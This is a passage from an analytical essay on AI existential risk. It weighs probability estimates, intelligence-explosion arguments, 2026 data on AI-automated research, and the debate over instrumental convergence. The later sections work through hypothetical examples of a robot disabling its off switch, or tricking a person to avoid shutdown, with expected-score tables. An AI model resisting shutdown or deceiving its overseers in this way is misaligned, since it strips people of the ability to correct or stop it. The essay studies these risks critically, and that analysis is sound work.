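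His other objection was to the conjunctive shape of Carlsmith's argument. Soares thinks it is more natural to list the things that must all go right if we are to survive, so that a single failure can be enough to ruin us. When he did put figures on the original argument he used only three stages. He gave 85 per cent to APS systems being feasible by 2070, 95 per cent to alignment being hard in the relevant sense if they are, and 95 per cent to catastrophe if both of those hold:

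0.85 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.77

Carlsmith's three-premise version gives 4.6 per cent, so the number of stages cannot explain why he and Soares disagree. They disagree about how hard alignment is and how competently people will respond when it goes wrong. Turning the list round doesn't settle either question. Soares's two estimates of 95 per cent need as much support as Thorstad's very low figures, and they rest mainly on his expectation that institutions will behave incompetently. There is some evidence against that expectation. Carlsmith points out that people have held back from human cloning, and that fewer countries have nuclear weapons than he thinks he would have predicted in 1950.

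### Adelstein's five ways out

Adelstein wrote his estimate in reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, whose near-certainty he thinks is unjustified. He lists five things, any one of which would be enough to save us, and estimates the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones have failed.

| Way out | Chance that it saves us | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
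| Ordinary training is enough to align them | 70% | 27% |
| Researchers align them with better methods | 70% | 8.1% |
| A near miss leads people to shut AI down | 60% | 3.2% |
| The AI is unable to kill or disempower everyone | 20% | 2.6% |

The last figure is the product of the five chances of failure:

0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.026

He had at first given the last way out 30 per cent, which made the total 2.3 per cent. He lowered it after learning that advanced models could probably run on a personal computer.

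Most of his optimism is about alignment. Developers reward a model for good behaviour and correct it for bad, and he thinks this naturally produces a model that behaves well, as he says present ones mostly do. If that fails, researchers can test a model thousands of times in the same situation, read its reasoning and perhaps build a lie detector for it. They will also have help from AI. He is less sure about the shutdown, where his evidence is how people turned against nuclear power after Chernobyl. On whether an AI could win, he points out that John von Neumann, possibly the cleverest person ever, could not have taken over the world.

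Adelstein calls it insane that the world is running a 2.6 per cent risk, and compares it to being driven by a ten-year-old who has never driven before. He thinks readers are more likely to die because of a misaligned superintelligence than in a car accident, and he urges them to take jobs in alignment research. He considers it unreasonable to put the risk well below 1 per cent. The 2.6 per cent covers only misaligned AI. He puts the chance that AI will cause extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways, such as misuse, at about 8 per cent, which brings his total to around 10 per cent.

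Carlsmith's 5 per cent covers the period up to 2070, while Adelstein's 2.6 per cent extends into the very distant future. If we assume that somebody builds the dangerous kind of system, Carlsmith's estimate rises to about 8 per cent and Adelstein's to 2.9 per cent.

### Harms's reply

*Bentham’s Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* (Harms, 2026) goes through the five stages one at a time. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, praises Adelstein for taking a 2.6 per cent risk of losing the world as seriously as it deserves. But he thinks the estimate contains all three errors Yudkowsky described.

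Harms objects to Adelstein's 10 per cent estimate of the chance that nobody builds superintelligence. It seems wild to him to suppose that people might go for many centuries with nothing better than today's chatbots. He also objects that the estimate includes a worldwide ban. The book's thesis is about what happens if somebody builds superintelligence, and its authors want a ban to prevent that. Someone who feels safer because there may be a ban therefore agrees with them.

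On ordinary training, Harms denies that present models are well aligned and says they mostly look friendly because they are too weak to do real harm. He argues that a model trained on people's approval learns to say what they like to hear. He says this is why OpenAI's GPT-4o became a flatterer, and that if slaveholders had trained a model this way, it would have learnt to argue for slavery. Harms first took Adelstein to mean only training on human ratings. When a reader suggested that Adelstein meant all the usual methods, Harms checked with Adelstein and accepted the correction, which weakens this part of the reply. The same reader argued that an AI does not need a perfect grasp of ethics and only has to behave better than the person whose job it takes. Harms agreed that it need not be perfect but wanted a higher standard for a system that might gain a great deal of power.

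Harms's best point is that the stage for better methods only matters if ordinary training has failed, yet Adelstein's reasons for optimism there include ordinary training methods, such as guiding a model's drives with rewards and training it in many different situations. Harms calls this counting the same evidence twice. He suggests combining the two stages into one with a 91 per cent chance of success, since 1 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.91. This is useful for any pair of similar stages, because many people who would accept two successive 70 per cent chances might hesitate to say they were 91 per cent sure that researchers would align superintelligence in time and that every company that mattered would use the solution.

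Harms also doesn't think the estimate can be defended by appealing to help from AI. If we do not yet know how to align an AI, we can't simply trust its advice about alignment and would have to check all of it. He compares this to hiring a contractor of doubtful loyalty to write a bank's software, where checking 90 per cent of the code would not make the money 90 per cent safe.

Harms is most scornful about the shutdown. For it to save us, an AI must do something frightening, and people must notice, join forces against it, win, and then keep an existing technology banned more or less for ever. Adelstein had written that five stages at 80 per cent each come to about one in three. Harms quotes this back at him, since by the same arithmetic the shutdown has about a 33 per cent chance of working, not 60. Chernobyl did not end nuclear power, and Harms expects that governments frightened by an AI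 disaster would take over the research and race one another.

The argument is good but not conclusive, because splitting the shutdown into five parts invites the errors that Harms criticizes elsewhere. For example, people who have just fought off an AI together would be more willing than usual to ban it. Still, he shows that a single way of avoiding catastrophe can itself depend on a chain of conditions. Adelstein's claim that any one of five things would save us can therefore be compatible with Soares's claim that many things must go right.

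At the last stage, where the AI might be unable to win, Harms again points out that we have already assumed a superintelligence exists, its goals are wrong and nobody has shut it down. It no longer has to hide its experiments, and it can earn money, hire people and use laboratories. Unlike von Neumann, it can also copy itself and be in many places at once. Adelstein replied by email that some people would do what the AI wanted and that it could have robots built, but that this still might not be enough. His doubt seems fair, and he puts the chance that the AI would be unable to win at only 20 per cent, so he and Harms do not disagree by much.

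Harms adds that the list leaves out some routes to disaster. One dangerous system could do terrible damage even if all the others were aligned, people could lose control gradually, and there may be dangers nobody has thought of.

He also attacks the way Adelstein picks his figures. Adelstein had said that if we take the outside view of each step, meaning that we go by how such questions usually turn out and don't rely on a detailed theory, there is a lot of uncertainty at every one. Harms imagines doing the same with survival. To live with superintelligence for a hundred years, humanity has to get through 2026, then 2027, and so on. He knows nothing in particular about 2093, so a 99 per cent chance of surviving it feels reasonable. If he gives every year the same figure, the chance of disaster is

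1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.63

or 63 per cent. At 99.9 per cent a year it would be under 10 per cent, and at 99 per cent a month disaster would be practically certain. Hardly anyone's intuition can tell 99 from 99.9 per cent, so the answer depends mainly on how he happened to divide up the century. The example is a parody, and it commits the multiple-stage fallacy in reverse on purpose.

In a defence that Harms quotes, Adelstein says he did condition on the earlier stages. Each of his figures is for a world in which the previous ways out have failed, and he thinks the next one would still have a decent chance. He contrasts this with Nate Silver's forecast about Trump, who would very probably have survived the remaining stages if he had survived three. Adelstein also says, correctly, that people often make the opposite mistake of forgetting to multiply at all.

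This answers the charge that Adelstein multiplied the wrong kind of probability, but it doesn't show that his conditional probabilities are right. He gives better methods the same 70 per cent as ordinary ones, which looks doubtful. If companies had trained a superintelligence with every ordinary method and it still had dangerous goals, we would have learnt that alignment is harder than he thinks, that friendly behaviour in earlier models was a poor guide, and that a company had gone ahead anyway. Each of those should lower our confidence in the next attempt.

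### Changing the numbers

We can test how much this matters by changing the two alignment stages and leaving the others alone. If ordinary training and better methods each have a 40 per cent chance of working instead of 70, the total is

0.9 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.104

or 10.4 per cent, four times Adelstein's figure. If each has a 90 per cent chance, the total falls to 0.3 per cent. So a change of 20 or 30 points in two judgements, neither of which anyone can measure, moves the risk from one in ten to about one in 350. The first and last stages matter much less. Even if superintelligence is certain to arrive and certain to be able to defeat us, the total rises only to 3.6 per cent.

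The next table does this for each way out. The third column gives the total if that way out has no chance of working and the other four keep Adelstein's figures. The last column gives how probable that way out would have to be to bring the total below 1 in 1,000, with the other four unchanged.

| Way out | Adelstein's figure | Total if it cannot work | Needed for a total below 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
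| Nobody builds it | 10% | 2.9% | 96.6% |
| Ordinary training | 70% | 8.6% | 98.9% |
| Better methods | 70% | 8.6% | 98.9% |
| Shutdown | 60% | 6.5% | 98.5% |
| Unable to win | 20% | 3.2% | 97% |

Most of the disagreement is about alignment. If neither alignment stage can work, which is roughly what Yudkowsky and Soares believe, the total rises to 29 per cent, eleven times Adelstein's estimate. The shutdown is the next largest source of disagreement. The choice between Adelstein's view and Harms's therefore depends much more on whether training gives AI systems the goals their makers intend than on whether a superintelligence could beat an army. Harms gives no total of his own, but he thinks that anyone who puts the risk below 5 per cent, assuming that somebody builds superintelligence, is overconfident or uninformed.

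To bring the estimate below 1 in 1,000 by changing a single stage, a sceptic has to be nearly certain about that stage. For example, she would need to be 98.9 per cent sure that ordinary training will align a superintelligence, although nobody has yet trained one and present models already flatter their users. Alternatively, she would need to be 97 per cent sure that a superintelligence could not disempower us even if it wanted to and nobody had shut it down. Similarly, with the other figures on Carlsmith's list unchanged, his figure for the alignment stage would have to fall from 40 per cent to under 0.8 per cent.

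Spreading the optimism over all five stages is much easier. If every way out has a 75 per cent chance of working, the total risk is 0.25⁵, or slightly less than 1 in 1,000, and no single figure looks extreme. Two of the figures would still be far from Adelstein's, because the sceptic would have to put a 75 per cent chance both on nobody ever building superintelligence and on it being unable to defeat us if somebody did.

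She would also need the five figures to be right together. Suppose she allows a 10 per cent chance that she has been too hopeful about everything, and that in that case each way out has only a 30 per cent chance of working. The risk is then

0.9 × 0.25⁵ + 0.1 × 0.7⁵ = 0.018

or 1.8 per cent, about eighteen times the figure she started with.

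## Limits to self-improvement

Winfield's third condition, that an AI improves itself until it is superintelligent, goes back to a 1965 article by the British statistician I. J. Good. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control.

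The argument leaves open how much better each machine will be, and a series of improvements can go on forever without adding up to much. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, calls the missing premise the proportionality thesis. It holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Under this thesis, if people can build a system 10 per cent more intelligent than themselves, that system can build one 10 per cent more intelligent again, and 49 such steps lead to more than a hundred times human intelligence.

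Chalmers, a philosopher who takes the explosion seriously, admits that the thesis could fail. Human intelligence might be close to an upper limit, or people might be unable to build anything cleverer than themselves. He thinks diminishing returns are perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind. Suppose the first step is a gain of 10 per cent, the next 5 per cent, the next 2.5 per cent and so on. The steps never stop, but

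1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 × 1.0125 × … = 1.21

so no system would ever be more than about 21 per cent more intelligent than the people who started the process.

Chalmers expects better returns because small differences in ability seem to matter a great deal. He suggests that Turing was only somewhat better at design than an average person, but Turing designed a computer while the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, replies that this is a single example from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. He also points out that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers.

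Chalmers's argument avoids the second objection because it doesn't need a single quantity called intelligence. It needs only some ability that makes a system better at creating systems with more of the same ability. His example is programming, which we can at least measure. But a machine that kept getting better at programming would matter to the rest of us only if other abilities, such as science or strategy, also improved, and Chalmers leaves open whether they would.

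### The complexity brake

In October 2011 Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves published "The Singularity Isn't Near" in *Technology Review*, a reply to Ray Kurzweil, whose predictions also provoked Winfield's first post. Kurzweil relied on a "law of accelerating returns", which holds that information technology improves exponentially. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes his expectation that the twenty-first century would bring as much progress as 20,000 years at the current rate.

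Allen and Greaves answered that such laws "will work until they don't", in a passage that *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011) reproduces. They argued that faster computers would not be enough without much smarter software, which nobody could write without first understanding human cognition. That understanding would come slowly because of what they called the complexity brake. As scientists study a natural system more deeply, they need more specialized knowledge and more complicated theories. The problem is severe for the brain, because the closer neuroscientists look, the more variation they find. *Existential risk from AI*, a collection of extracts, includes their further point that breakthroughs come irregularly and seldom when predicted.

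They compared the task to simulating a bird's flight, which would take more than a complete diagram of the bird's anatomy. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* repeated the comparison at the time. The comparison partly works against them, because engineers built aeroplanes without simulating birds. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* breaks the argument into steps and lists three ways of getting the software: understanding the brain, copying it, or making something equivalent from scratch. It concludes that the article alone offers too little support to assess the argument. Developers of language models have since taken the third way, without the theory of intelligence that Winfield also thought necessary.

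The claim about brains has not held up well, but the brake could still apply to AI research if each advance requires more specialized knowledge than the last. Winfield likewise wrote that each gain in intelligence would be harder to get.

A week later, Kurzweil (2011) complained in *Kurzweil responds* that Allen had apparently not read the book whose title he was parodying. His best argument was that one technology replaces another. As engineers in the 1950s reached the limits of shrinking vacuum tubes, they put more effort into finding the next technology, and computers kept improving. He also compared technological progress to a gas, in which each molecule moves unpredictably while the whole obeys exact laws. That comparison is weak. A gas is predictable because enormous numbers of molecules average out, whereas only a few companies make the most advanced chips, and they all depend on the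 same suppliers and physics.

Kurzweil argued that the brain's design cannot be as complicated as Allen and Greaves thought, because it has to fit into the genome. He estimated the design information at tens of millions of bytes, which produce some 100 trillion connections by repeating the same patterns many times. Language models partly support his argument, since a few hundred lines of code can define one and most of its abilities come from training. But a short design can still be very hard to find. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to get from the first nervous systems to ours.

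### Three kinds of growth

Most of this disagreement is about how strongly intelligence speeds up its own growth, which a single equation can express:

dI/dt = kI^a

Here I is the intelligence of the best AI system, on a scale that starts at 1, and dI/dt is the rate at which it rises. The constant k sets the overall pace. The exponent a says how much a more intelligent system speeds up further progress. If a = 0, intelligence makes no difference to the pace and I rises by the same amount every year. If a = 1, doubling the intelligence doubles the rate of improvement. Starting from I = 1, the solutions are

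I = e^(kt) when a = 1

I = [1 + (1 − a)kt]^(1/(1 − a)) for any other a

When a is above 1, the part in square brackets reaches zero at time 1/((a − 1)k), and I becomes infinite. The table uses k = 0.1.

| Time | a = 0.5 | a = 1 | a = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 15 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 19 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 20 | 4 | 7.4 | infinite |

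With a = 0.5, intelligence keeps rising, but its growth rate falls from 10 per cent a year to 5 per cent by year 20. With a = 1, the rate stays at 10 per cent for ever. With a = 1.5, the rate keeps climbing, and intelligence becomes infinite at year 20. Nothing physical can become infinite, so the equation must fail before then, but by year 19 the system is already 400 times as intelligent as when it started.

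At time 5 the three columns are almost the same, so anyone measuring AI progress during those years, with the usual measurement error, could not tell which curve it was following.

The proportionality thesis corresponds to a = 1 if every generation takes equally long to build. Chalmers also considers machines that get both faster and cleverer. If each generation needs two subjective years to build the next, but runs twice as fast as the one before, the generations take two years, one year, six months and so on, so infinitely many fit into four years.

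Bostrom's model in *Superintelligence* has a = 2. In it, the growth rate of intelligence is the design effort going into AI divided by "recalcitrance", the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence. Bostrom assumes that effort is proportional to I and recalcitrance is inversely proportional to I, so the growth rate is proportional to I². Thorstad reports that intelligence in this model grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months.

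At the other end, the technologist Ramez Naam supposed that the difficulty of designing a mind might rise with the square of its intelligence. He calculated that an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could design a machine only 70 per cent as intelligent as itself. This leaves out the possibility of working for longer, since an AI with as much time as the team had could design something better than itself. In the growth equation, Naam's assumption gives a = 0, so progress would continue at a steady pace and never explode.

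### Why the exponent might be low

Thorstad, who gave the lowest estimate among Carlsmith's reviewers, grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human level. He objects only to the claim that explosive growth will follow. He says such growth would be extraordinary, so its defenders need very good evidence that it will happen and will last.

His example of growth that didn't last is the human population. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a curve of the a > 1 kind to past population figures, and the curve reaches infinity on 13 November 2026. That date is now a few weeks away, the population is a little over eight billion, and its growth rate has been falling since the 1960s.

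Thorstad expects AI progress to slow for several reasons. The first is that good ideas become harder to find because researchers find the easy ones first. For example, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of inflation-adjusted research spending in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s. He adds that using AI to do the research would not help with this, because the difficulty lies in the problem rather than the researcher.

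Another reason is bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process can go infinitely fast and the remaining tenth cannot go any faster, the whole process becomes only ten times as fast. In general, if a share p of the work speeds up, the greatest possible gain is

maximum speed-up = 1/(1 − p)

AI research needs chips, and chips need mines, factories and power stations. It is hard to believe that all of these could become thousands of times faster at once.

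Computer hardware is already close to its physical limits, with transistors in the best chips only about ten times as wide as an atom. But limits on transistors don't show that intelligence has to stop near the human level. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to reach the upper limit of intelligence. That seems right, since our brains are constrained by the energy we get from food and by the size of the birth canal.

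Thorstad's most frequent example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. By 2014, each doubling required eighteen times as much research as in 1971. He cites this against Bostrom, who had supposed that roughly constant effort produced the doublings, and Thorstad is right about the history. However, the figure measures effort per doubling, and the later doublings added far more transistors. At one doubling every two years, the number of transistors on a chip rose about three-million-fold over those 43 years, so the research needed for each extra transistor fell enormously.

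A defender of the intelligence explosion can therefore use the same example to argue the opposite. Chalmers quotes an early article in which Yudkowsky imagined computers doing the research themselves, so that each doubling in speed brought the next one sooner. Yudkowsky later marked the article obsolete. If machine research had grown in proportion to the number of transistors, it would have increased three-million-fold, when an eighteenfold increase was enough. Even if it had grown only with the fifth root of that number, it would have increased about twentyfold and just kept up. The fact that ideas get harder to find does not settle whether a is above or below 1, because the supply of researchers may grow faster than the difficulty. Thorstad himself notes that several models of an explosion already include diminishing returns.

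However, the calculation makes the defenders' case look stronger than it is, because it leaves out everything research needs besides researchers. A chip factory, for example, costs billions of dollars and takes years to build, and even a more intelligent designer would have to wait for it.

Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows more slowly than hardware improves. He points out that if intelligence had kept pace with transistor counts, computers would now be 33 million times as intelligent as in 1972, which hardly anyone would claim. He cites work by Neil Thompson and colleagues on chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil exploration. In each case, computing power grew exponentially while performance improved roughly linearly.

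Part of that result depends on the scale. On chess's Elo scale, a lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one, and every further 400 points multiplies the odds by ten, so steady gains in rating mean exponential growth in the odds of winning. Chalmers had noticed the general problem that if his argument works on one scale of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on another, such as a logarithmic one. Weather forecasting is better evidence for Thorstad, because the practical value of an extra day's forecast doesn't depend on the scale used to measure progress. Forecasters have gained about one extra day of useful forecast per decade, despite vastly more powerful computers.

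Yudkowsky looks to human evolution for evidence instead. In *New report*, which outlines his paper on the economics of an intelligence explosion, he suggests that most of the difference between *Homo sapiens* and our ancestor *Australopithecus* was probably better "software" and not just a bigger brain. If fairly modest changes to an ape's brain led to spacecraft, returns on intelligence were not diminishing much as our ancestors approached the human level. But he also raises the possibility that our ancestors made a one-time gain when they became able to accumulate knowledge. If that explains most of the gap between us and chimpanzees, the next increase in intelligence may bring much less, particularly for AI systems that have already learnt from most of what people have written.

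### AI doing AI research in 2026

For decades nobody could test these arguments, because no machine did AI research. In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. The company also said it had found no sustained doubling of the pace of development. Anthropic reported both findings itself and used its own models to make the ratings for the index.

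The two findings are consistent. If Claude did 26 per cent of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before, the formula for bottlenecks gives a maximum speed-up of 1/0.74, or about 1.35 times. This is only a rough guide, because the index doesn't measure shares of working time and Claude also helps with work that people lead. By the same formula, doubling the speed of research requires a share of at least 50 per cent, and a tenfold gain requires at least 90 per cent. The lack of a doubling in 2026 is therefore weak evidence against an explosion later. The jump from 1 to 26 per cent in six months is also weaker evidence for an explosion than it seems, since the last few per cent of the work may be the hardest to hand over and would increase the speed most.

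Writing code is evidently no longer the main obstacle at Anthropic. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), the company said that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code it merged in May, another self-reported figure. Outside the AI companies, Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Yang found that AI tools raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180 per cent but the number of software releases by only 30 per cent, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). People remain a bottleneck because they still have to decide what to build, check it and agree to release it.

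OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that, by its own measurements, it had an "automated research intern", a system that completes well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. But Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) that more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range still needed human intervention.

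Kirgis and colleagues (2026) ran an independent test in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave Claude Opus 4.8 agents the research questions from two unpublished conference papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Two cases is a very small sample, and more capable models have come out since, but the failure fits the sceptics' view that research judgement is harder to automate than programming.

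If AI were already greatly speeding up its own development, general measures of ability should show it. The best score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. That is about 16 points a year, against an average of about 14 a year since September 2024, so the rise has been close to a straight line. Companies also spent far more on computing in 2026 than in 2025, so a sceptic can argue that keeping up the same pace now takes much more money. But an index, like a chess rating, can rise in a straight line while something that matters more grows exponentially.

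In September 2026 more than twenty researchers published a joint paper about where the automation of AI research could lead. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. The Brazilian magazine *Exame* reported in *Pace of AI evolution could become uncontrollable in the coming years, says study* (2026) that, on some tentative extrapolations, AI could automate research projects lasting months by mid-2028. Pachocki and Clark know better than most what is happening inside their companies, but those companies also benefit if people believe their products will soon be extremely powerful. An extrapolation to 2028 also assumes that the trend will hold, which Allen, Greaves and Thorstad doubt. The evidence so far shows that AI does a growing share of AI research, but not yet what the exponent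 is.

### Catastrophe without an explosion

If the sceptics are right about self-improvement, they have a good answer to Bostrom and Yudkowsky's argument, in which one system becomes so powerful so quickly that nobody can compete with it. This does not answer Carlsmith's argument, whose premises don't include an intelligence explosion. Thorstad approves of the attempt to argue for existential risk without one, but thinks it leaves risk researchers with more to prove.

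Slower growth in AI capabilities gives rival companies and governments time to catch up, so a single system is less likely to dominate or suddenly take over. But it does less to rule out several dangerous systems, or people gradually handing over control to AI that they can no longer understand.

Thorstad also says that an AI without extraordinary powers might be unable to destroy humanity. The AI systems Carlsmith describes would have to rely on hacking, money, persuasion and perhaps weapons, and Thorstad wants a detailed account of how they could permanently disempower everyone. He notes that even a deliberate attempt to kill everyone with all existing nuclear weapons would probably fail. His demand for detail is fair, but the nuclear comparison is limited, because survivors of a nuclear war would not face an opponent that planned its next move, and because Carlsmith's catastrophe is a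 permanent loss of power, which need not kill everyone.

Thorstad's last point is that slower progress puts the danger further away, when people will know more and today's safety methods may be out of date. This argument looked stronger when he wrote it than it does in 2026, because AI has advanced quickly without any proven intelligence explosion. He notes that if intelligence doubled every two years, it would take twenty years to rise a thousandfold, which he considers too slow to be an intelligence explosion in the usual sense. But few governments could adapt comfortably to even this ordinary exponential growth over twenty years.

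Slower growth would still lower the risk if people used the time to correct mistakes. Adelstein puts the chance that a near miss leads to a shutdown at 60 per cent. Raising it to 80 per cent would cut his estimate of the risk from 2.6 to 1.3 per cent. The extra time could also make a shutdown harder, because companies and governments would have longer to connect AI to power grids, banks and armies before anything alarmed them.

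## Pinker and LeCun on intelligence without a wish to dominate

Winfield's fourth condition is that a superintelligent AI starts to consume resources, "accidentally or maliciously". He did not argue against it, but other sceptics consider it the weakest step in the argument for existential risk. They say that if a machine has no wish for power, it hardly matters how clever it becomes.

The psychologist Steven Pinker gave the best-known version of this argument in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (2015). He accused people who fear AI of projecting "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. He defined intelligence as the ability to find new ways of attaining a goal, and argued that the goal has to come from elsewhere. Despots want to rule because natural selection shaped certain brain circuits in one species of primate. Pinker found it telling that few prophets of AI imagined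 it developing "along female lines", able to solve problems but with no desire to kill or dominate anyone. In a later essay, *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, he traced the fear to a bad inference. People used their intelligence to tame or exterminate other animals, but a cleverer machine would follow that pattern with us only if it also had our rivalries.

Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador made a similar case in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019). They wrote that intelligence doesn't produce a drive to dominate, any more than horns do. Female Asian elephants are highly intelligent and live in close groups without a clear hierarchy, while the males fight over mates. Orangutans are also intelligent and mostly live alone. AI systems never had to survive and reproduce, so LeCun and Zador saw no reason for them to have a survival instinct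 unless somebody built one in.

This is a plausible account of where human ambition comes from, but it leaves out harm done without any wish to dominate. Palm-oil companies, for example, have cleared much of the orangutans' forest because they wanted the land. Pinker's argument deals well with the word "maliciously" in Winfield's condition, but it applies much less to "accidentally".

Michael Shermer, writing in Skeptic, goes further than Pinker and questions whether a machine can want anything. He quotes the science writer Michael Chorost, who holds that an AI without feelings cannot want to do anything, and that an AI with feelings would learn right from wrong because people would punish it for behaving badly. But a program can pursue a goal without feelings, as a chess program does when it takes your queen. Punishment also works only while people are stronger than the AI, and it sometimes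 teaches the one punished to avoid getting caught.

### From a goal to a subgoal

Pinker and LeCun argue that intelligence does not by itself bring a wish to dominate, and they conclude that capable machines will not seek power. Risk researchers accept the premise, which is very close to what Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, summarises the thesis as the claim that there is no intrinsic connection between how intelligent an agent is and what it ultimately wants. The thesis is not reassuring, because it also implies that an intelligent machine will not automatically want to help us.

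Risk researchers deny the conclusion because of instrumental convergence, the claim that the same means are useful for very different final goals. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued for it in 2008 and Bostrom in 2012. The means usually listed include staying switched on, keeping one's present goals, and acquiring resources, information and greater intelligence. Most of these are forms of power, so an AI might seek power only as a means to another goal, as a traveller buys a ticket to get somewhere.

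Stuart Russell's standard example is a robot that fetches coffee. Suppose it scores 1 if it delivers the coffee and 0 if it doesn't, and there is a 10 per cent chance that somebody will switch it off on the way. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected score is 0.9. If it disables the switch first, with a 2 per cent chance of spilling the coffee, its expected score is 0.98. A robot that maximises its expected score will therefore disable the switch. Nobody gave it a survival instinct, and its own existence affects its score only by letting it deliver the coffee.

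The table adds other possibilities, with invented numbers. In two of them, the designers try to prevent the problem by subtracting half a point if the robot touches the switch.

| What the robot does | Chance of delivering | Penalty | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the switch alone | 90% | 0 | 0.90 |
| Disables the switch, with no penalty in place | 98% | 0 | 0.98 |
| Disables the switch, with the penalty in place | 98% | 0.5 | 0.48 |
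| Tricks the person into leaving, which the designers forgot to penalise | 95% | 0 | 0.95 |
| Attacks the person, whose friends may come to help | 70% | 0 | 0.70 |

The penalty fully deters the act it covers, but the robot then does best by tricking the person into leaving, because that also keeps it running and carries no penalty. Attacking the person is a bad plan only because other people are strong enough to intervene. LeCun and Russell mostly disagree about how often a real system would be in the situation described in the fourth row.

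Pinker calls stories about accidental dangers of this kind self-refuting, because they require people clever enough to build an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to give it control without testing it, and an AI brilliant enough to rearrange matter but too stupid to understand what we meant. His point about testing is fair, but his point about understanding conflicts with his own principle that being smart is not the same as wanting something. If that principle is right, an AI could know exactly what we meant and still pursue something else, just as a confidence trickster understands what his victim wants and cheats him anyway.

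### The argument on Facebook

When LeCun posted the 2019 article on Facebook, Russell, Yoshua Bengio and others replied at length. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the conversation. LeCun did not deny that the coffee robot would disable its switch, but said the example would matter only in a fantasy world where people were smart enough to design superintelligent machines yet gave them "moronic objectives with no safeguards". He added that cars without brakes would also kill people, but nobody builds cars that way.

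He also pointed out that the robot has no reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee. That is right for a single cup, but it is less reassuring for the jobs companies most want to automate, such as running a warehouse, because those jobs are never finished. LeCun further argued that subgoals are much weaker motives than built-in ones, since orangutans would otherwise seek dominance as a means to other things. This may be true of apes, but a program that only maximises a score has no built-in motives that could outweigh the subgoal.

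Zador had a different objection to the example. He doubted that harming people would be the best plan for any realistic robot, because they would retaliate, perhaps with protector robots of their own. An all-powerful robot would have endless gentler options, such as putting a force field round its off switch. Russell answered that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he is trying to prevent. Zador's point makes murder less likely, but people could still lose control of the robot.

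Russell then moved from toy robots to large companies. LeCun had mentioned that Facebook, where he directed AI research, no longer chose posts to maximise clicks. Russell took this as proof that clever people do put the wrong objective into a very powerful system, since Facebook had done so and had to change it. LeCun thought it showed the remedy working, because the company noticed the bad effects and corrected them. Both were right about Facebook, but the case doesn't show what would happen with a system that had both a reason and the ability to prevent the correction.

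By the end they agreed on a good deal, and LeCun proposed four points of agreement: nobody can foresee every consequence of a set of incentives, people must therefore be able to update a machine's objectives, they must do so whenever bad effects appear, and it should be easy to train small changes by interacting with the machine. He thought they still disagreed about the risk of accidentally building a system powerful enough to threaten humanity, with bad objectives that people could somehow no longer change. He believed existential threats "have to be explicitly designed as such", but Russell gave climate change as a counterexample, since nobody designed it.

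Bengio suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of fixing the problem, while Russell was not. Bengio also worried that as systems become more powerful, mistakes do more harm and leave less time to react. LeCun's confidence that mistakes can be corrected depends on the early ones being small.

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who writes as TurnTrout, later criticized both sides for not asking how probable it is that seeking power is the best policy, or that a system will learn to seek it, given what we know about the goals it might have. Russell had shown that one robot would seek power, and Zador had replied that most would not, but nobody had a way to count how many would.

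### How much power is enough

Turner and colleagues tried to do the counting in 2021. They considered agents that move between states of a simple world, each with a reward, and asked what happens when the same rewards are shuffled among the states. Suppose an agent can settle in any of ten states, one of which is being switched off. If the ten rewards are all different, being switched off has the highest reward in one shuffle out of ten, and in the other nine the agent does better by staying on. Their theorems show more generally that for most shuffles it is better to keep more options open.

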